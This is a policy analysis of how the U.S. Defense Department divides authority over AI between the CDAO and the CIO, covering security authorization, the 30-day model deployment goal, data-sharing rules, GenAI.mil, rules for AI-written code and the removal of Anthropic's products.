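*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (U.S. Congress, 2025) requires a security framework for the AI that DoD buys, with requirements that weigh costs against benefits. *CMMC for AI?* (Ferraro, Growley and colleagues, 2026) explains that DoD must write the framework into its contracting rules. According to AFCEA, an association for defense communications and technology professionals, the same act requires the CIO and the military services' CIOs to create an "expedited review process" for products seeking an ATO.

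A bipartisan Senate bill would add reporting requirements for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

There is no known public record of the board's waivers. Kane and Chaudhry credit DoD with removing non-statutory barriers that were "long overdue for removal". They associate the board with this effort but do not name a rule it waived, so it is unclear whether the board has changed any ATO requirement.

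### A new model within 30 days

Hegseth also ordered the CDAO to arrange with vendors for the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release. He made this a main criterion for buying models. For a new model on GenAI.mil, the work would go roughly as follows:

| Stage | Who acts | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain the model | The CDAO and the vendor | They cannot agree on a contract |
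| Check the hosting | DISA and the platform's security staff | The cloud service lacks authorization for the data |
| Assess the model's security | The platform's security and AI staff | They find a severe weakness |
| Test its performance | The CDAO and its testers | The model does not work well enough |
| Accept the risk | The platform's authorizing official | The official refuses or requires a new authorization |
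| Release and monitor it | The CDAO | The CDAO withdraws the model |

Staff can do some of this work in parallel. If the vendor already offers its models through an authorized cloud service, the hosting check could be short, and 30 days looks feasible. If the service is new to DoD, its authorization could easily take all 30 days. The CDAO could also ask vendors for access before public release, which would give testers more time before the deadline.

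The CDAO can stop a deployment by declining to buy or release the model, but it also has to meet the deadline. The CIO has less direct control. It can act through DISA if the hosting needs a new provisional authorization, or it can tighten the rules for everyone. If the model runs on already authorized hosting, the platform's authorizing official makes the decision.

Neither Hegseth's strategy nor the CIO's guide identifies the official who authorizes GenAI.mil to run on military networks. If that official works for the CDAO, the CDAO is responsible for both meeting the deadline and accepting the risk. An official in another office would be more independent. If the official refuses authorization, the CDAO can ask Michael to take the matter to the board or the deputy secretary.

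The assessment workload is also growing. In May 2026 DoD raised the number of vendors authorized to supply frontier models for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. Kane and Chaudhry argue that DoD did not expand its evaluation staff and facilities to match. If each vendor released a model every three months, DoD would have to assess 32 models a year for those networks alone.

The House subcommittee's text would write the 30-day goal into law for platforms that serve several parts of DoD. The CDAO would lead and coordinate with the CIO on a faster authorization process that reuses existing evidence and security controls. The CDAO would also have to measure how long authorization and deployment take and report to Congress every year through fiscal year 2030. The proposal would keep existing testing and evaluation requirements.

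### The argument over speed

Hegseth argues for faster authorization because delays also put troops at risk. In a January 2026 speech, he said that barriers to authorization and testing were "now treated as operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. A unit that waits six months for an ATO may spend that time using a worse model or none at all. Authorizing officials can overlook this risk because a breach is easier to trace to them than a delay.

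However, he gave no figures for how long authorization delays AI tools. According to Kane and Chaudhry, DoD missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, even though the strategy had provided for a waiver board six months earlier. This suggests that rules were not the only cause of delay, though the board may have needed time to start work.

Kane and Chaudhry supported removing barriers but warn that rushed evaluation can defeat its purpose, because operators who do not know how a model fails will learn to distrust it and stop using it. Their argument is mainly about assurance and applies even if the model's hosting is perfectly secure. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on Trump's June memorandum promises both rapid adoption and systems that are "robust, steerable, controllable". Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum neither names an office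 to provide this assurance nor directs funding for it. Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for hearings on whether the rush leaves Americans exposed, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*.

According to Lawfare, Congress and the Pentagon agree more on cybersecurity, since Hegseth included "employed securely" in his definition of responsible AI. But they could still disagree about who should decide when a system is secure enough. Michael receives monthly reports on how fast the CDAO's projects are moving and is also responsible for the board that can waive security rules. An official in that position has a reason to see even a sound security objection as an obstacle.

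DoD can speed up much of the process without waivers by reusing evidence, adding models to authorized systems and monitoring them continuously, which the CIO's guidance already encourages. Waivers are harder to justify for GenAI.mil than for a small trial, because DoD intends the portal for three million people and a flaw in one model could affect many of them at once. A reasonable compromise would be to let the board waive duplicate paperwork but require the CIO's agreement before it waives a security test.

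That would depend on a CIO willing to refuse. Kirsten Davies, who was CIO for much of 2026, replaced Sean Cairncross as White House cyber director in November, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Pentagon CIO replaces White House cyber director Sean Cairncross in major shakeup*.

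## Who controls data, and who sets the rules for generative AI

Authorized AI tools need data to be useful, and DoD's components hold the data they collect. The Chief Data Officer, who is responsible for managing that data, was once under the CIO, but the CDAO now holds that post. No comparable post exists for generative AI. The CDAO runs the main portal, the CIO writes many of the rules for using generative AI tools, and two under secretaries have shaped the contracts.

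### How the CDAO became Chief Data Officer

Under Hicks's 2022 memo on roles, the Chief Data Officer worked with the CDAO but still reported through the CIO, as the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2020 required. The CDAO's charter ended this split in November 2024 by making the CDAO the Chief Data Officer. For this title, the charter cites the general law on chief data officers, Section 3520 of Title 44, and a White House budget office memo, but not the defense authorization act. It is unclear whether Congress had changed the reporting requirement by the time Hicks signed the charter. If the requirement still stands, the CDAO should report through the CIO when it acts as Chief Data Officer, but in practice it reports to Michael.

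Under the charter, the CDAO publishes a catalog of DoD's data, develops common data models and oversees how components manage their data.

On 13 March 2024, the CIO transferred two instructions on data sharing, 8320.02 and 8320.07, to the CDAO. Both also cover IT services, so the CDAO gained some say over an area that is otherwise the CIO's. The CIO kept responsibility for policy on information and records.

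The two fields are hard to separate because the same repair log is both training data for engineers building a model and a federal record that a clerk has to archive. The CIO also still writes rules about data when it regulates software. In the Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction on how components build and buy software, the CIO told them to make data schemas (descriptions of how data is organized) discoverable across DoD by default. A team building a logistics application would therefore publish its data schemas under a CIO instruction and list the data itself in the CDAO's catalog.

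### The data rules of January 2026

Hegseth's Department of War AI strategy of 9 January 2026 gave the CDAO much stronger powers over data. He told the office to enforce the "DoD Data Decrees", rules from 2021 on sharing data and making it readable by other systems. Components had until 8 February to deliver catalogs of their data, system interfaces and means of access at every classification level. A May 2021 memo had already required such catalogs, so the new deadline suggests that some were missing or out of date.

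He also authorized the CDAO to direct the release of any DoD data to cleared users with a valid purpose, "consistent with security guidelines". A component that refuses a CDAO request must justify the refusal to Michael within seven days. Michael then either fixes the problem or takes it to the deputy secretary.

Suppose the CDAO asks the Air Force for two years of fighter repair records so a contractor's cleared engineers can build an AI agent that orders spare parts. The Air Force refuses. Each record is unclassified, but thousands of them together would show how many jets can fly on a given day. The Air Force also doubts the contractor's system is secure enough to hold them.

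The CIO has no role in the procedure for settling this. The Air Force writes to Michael, who supervises the office that made the request. He can ask the CIO for an opinion but does not have to. Hegseth did not specify which security guidelines he meant, who interprets them, or whether the Air Force can withhold the records while Michael decides.

The CIO's rules still matter. The under secretary for intelligence and security decides whether the combined records are classified, but the CIO sets the security requirements for the contractor's system, and an authorizing official has to accept the risk of running it. If that official refuses, the engineers have nowhere to put the data, even if Michael orders its release. The CIO would also be involved if the records had to move between a secret and an unclassified network, because Hegseth told the CDAO to work with the CIO on "cross-domain data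 access".

If the Air Force had refused only because it disliked sharing, it could not have cited a security rule, and Michael could have overruled it quickly. The seven-day rule seems aimed at such refusals. It is less suited to real security disputes, because a week is little time to settle them and the person deciding has a stake in the outcome.

### From Task Force Lima to GenAI.mil

DoD's early work on generative AI also took place in the CDAO. Hicks set up Task Force Lima there in August 2023 to study possible uses of large language models, assess their risks and recommend policy. The CDAO closed it in December 2024 and created the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell to put the technology into use. The Department of Defense's *CDAO Organizational Structure* (2025), a chart from February, shows the cell with its own director.

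GenAI.mil followed in December 2025, with Google's Gemini as its first model. The Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force have all since adopted it as their preferred AI system for general use. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced a second model in February. In June, OpenAI was working with the CDAO toward a debut in "early July" (Kelley and Konkel, *OpenAI's ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in 'early July'*, 2026). ChatGPT launched on 31 August, together with xAI's Grok (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). The launch came almost seven months after OpenAI's announcement, which makes the 30-day goal for new models look ambitious, at least for a vendor that is not yet on the portal.

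The number of users grew quickly and then became harder to pin down:

| Date (2026) | Reported users |
|---|---|
| 20 June | 1.5 million |
| 2 July | Almost 1.7 million |
| 22 September | 1.7 million, about 500,000 of them heavy users |
| 24 September | More than 2 million in one week |

The June figure comes from *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026), and the July figure from *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026). James Mazol, Michael's deputy, gave the figures for 22 September at a conference, according to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026). The last figure comes from *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026). It contradicts Mazol's if both count the same thing. He may have been repeating a total from the summer.

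Mazol compared the portal's user count with the roughly 80,000 people in DoD who used generative AI when the second Trump administration began. Adoption has clearly been fast, but the number of users is a poor measure of what they can do with the tool. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official said that 20 minutes with a commercial model at home replaced four hours on government systems. The official could not build agents on GenAI.mil or connect it to an email inbox. But a different official had said in April that staff had used the portal to create 100,000 agents, and in July a CDAO task force was teaching sailors in Hawaii to build them. Access may vary between offices, or the two officials may have meant different things by "agent".

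### Who decides what on the portal

The CDAO chooses the models, but others largely set the terms its vendors accept. Hegseth told the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment to put "any lawful use" language into every DoD contract for AI services within 180 days. A vendor that agrees to it cannot forbid a use that the law allows. Hegseth told the CDAO to write benchmarks for "model objectivity", which were to become a main criterion for buying models. He also ordered it to bring all existing AI policy into line with his strategy, including any guidance that survives from Task Force Lima's time.

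Michael himself negotiated terms with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanging emails and draft contract language from December 2025 to March 2026, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The talks had begun over putting Anthropic's model Claude on GenAI.mil.

Computing power also limits what the CDAO can offer. Stanley, the CDAO's head, told the September conference that a shortage of capacity "scares me" and that DoD needed models of the right size for each task. The shortage depends partly on which models DoD uses, which Stanley decides, and partly on how much cloud computing it buys.

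DoD announced that all three models on the portal had cleared Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive unclassified data. The CDAO's staff presumably handle the portal's daily security under the CIO's rules. The CDAO's February 2025 chart includes its own chief information officer, separate from the DoD CIO, who would be an obvious person to do this. But the chart is older than the portal and does not show who accepts the risk of running the portal.

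The CIO's role may grow as the portal expands. Mazol said DoD would put frontier models on its secret and top secret networks and into special access programs, which have tighter limits on who may take part.

### The CIO's rules for AI-written code

Kirsten Davies, then the CIO, signed the instruction on software on 31 August 2026, the day ChatGPT and Grok joined the portal. It took effect on 8 September. Its section on AI covers programmers who use AI to write or test code, and these are the main requirements:

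- Developers remain accountable for code that AI generates or modifies, and a person must approve AI-generated changes to functions critical to security or safety.
- Nobody may enter non-public DoD information, including code, into a generative AI service unless the service resides on DoD systems and DoD has approved it.
- Reviewers must check AI-generated code for vulnerabilities, logical errors and possible breaches of copyright or license terms.
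- Vendors must guarantee by contract that they will not share DoD's data and prompts or use them to train models outside DoD.
- Teams must record which models, versions and significant datasets they used.

A Navy programmer could, for example, paste unclassified code for a scheduling tool into ChatGPT on GenAI.mil but not into the public version. If the model rewrote the tool's login page, the programmer or a colleague would have to review and approve the change. The instruction does not apply to software funded by research and early prototyping budgets until it moves into acquisition or operational use.

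Davies committed to making software policy in coordination with the under secretaries for acquisition and for research, and gave Michael the job of writing guidance on integrating AI into software. She gave the CDAO no role, though Michael could pass that guidance work to it because it reports to him. The omission is consistent with the January 2026 list of Principal Staff Assistants, which also left out the CDAO.

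The Department of War instruction covers much more than security. Components must set performance benchmarks for each AI capability, meet them before deployment and keep monitoring them afterward. They must also look for unintended bias. These are AI assurance tasks, an area the CDAO leads. The instruction requires benchmarks to follow DoD's "AI policy and guidance", so CDAO policy still applies. But if the CDAO's standards conflicted with the CIO's, a program manager would find only the CIO's in the instruction that governs software.

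The CDAO has been more active in acquiring the tools. In February 2026 it joined an Army-led search for commercial AI coding tools for use across DoD. The call for proposals said that DoD's programmers lacked standard access to tools "commonplace in the commercial sector", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Seeks AI-Enabled Coding Tools*. Any tool the Army and the CDAO pick must now meet Davies's conditions, including those in the CIO's guide to AI cybersecurity.

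None of these documents was signed by both offices. Davies alone approved the software instruction, the guide comes from the CIO's office, and Hegseth signed the strategy requiring the CDAO and the CIO to work together. The two offices may have issued joint guidance that is not public, perhaps the criteria for continuous authorization that they planned to write together.

### Removing Anthropic's products

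In 2026 DoD ordered the removal of Anthropic's AI from all its systems. Anthropic's model, Claude, had already passed DoD's security checks. In June 2025 DoD and the General Services Administration authorized it for sensitive unclassified data, and in July the CDAO awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million.

During the GenAI.mil talks, DoD told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions on how Claude could be used. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, which covered mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February 2026 Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk, and Claude never became available on GenAI.mil.

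Hegseth's written determination of 3 March rested on a joint recommendation from the CIO and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. They cited a risk analysis from the CIO but attached a four-page memo by Michael, the CDAO's superior. The court described that memo as the government's entire rationale. The CDAO, which had signed the contract, does not appear in the court's account of the decision.

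Davies then ordered the removal in a memo, which CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* dates to 6 March and the court dates to 5 March. She gave components 180 days to take Anthropic's products off all systems and networks. Contractors had to stop using them on DoD work. Only she could grant exemptions, and only for mission-critical activities with no viable alternative. Claude was then running in Maven, which the CDAO manages, so the CDAO would have had to apply to the CIO to keep it there.

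She issued a nearly identical memo on 2 April, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). The new memo moved the deadline to 29 September and dropped the description of Anthropic as "an unacceptable supply chain risk". DoD did not respond to the outlet's request for comment.

The change of wording bears on how much power the CIO has. The statute behind Hegseth's determination covers only national security systems, such as those for intelligence or command and control. Davies ordered the products off every DoD system, so she must have relied on something broader, perhaps the CIO's general authority over information technology or Hegseth's public order. If she relied on the CIO's general authority, a CIO could ban a model that the CDAO had bought and wanted to keep. The Anthropic case cannot settle this, because Davies was carrying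 out a decision that the Secretary and the President had already announced.

Carrying out the order took time. The Air Force did not issue its own version until 21 May, and its research laboratory wrote to contractors in July. Many contractors first had to find out whether their suppliers' software relied on Claude. By 10 September about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models, Michael told reporters, and Maven had switched months earlier.

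The courts have disagreed about the designation. On 27 August the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that DoD had retaliated unlawfully against Anthropic for its public criticism and had shown no sound basis for treating it as a saboteur. The court found that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once DoD had deployed it. But it accepted that DoD was free to choose its AI vendors, so the ruling did not affect the CDAO's ordinary power to stop buying a product. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). That ruling presumably came in the separate case in Washington, D.C., over a designation under a second law, which Michael had called the more important of the two.

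Michael concluded from the episode that DoD should not have relied on a single model for its classified work, regardless of its dispute with Anthropic. With three vendors on GenAI.mil, the CDAO could now drop one and users would still have a working tool.
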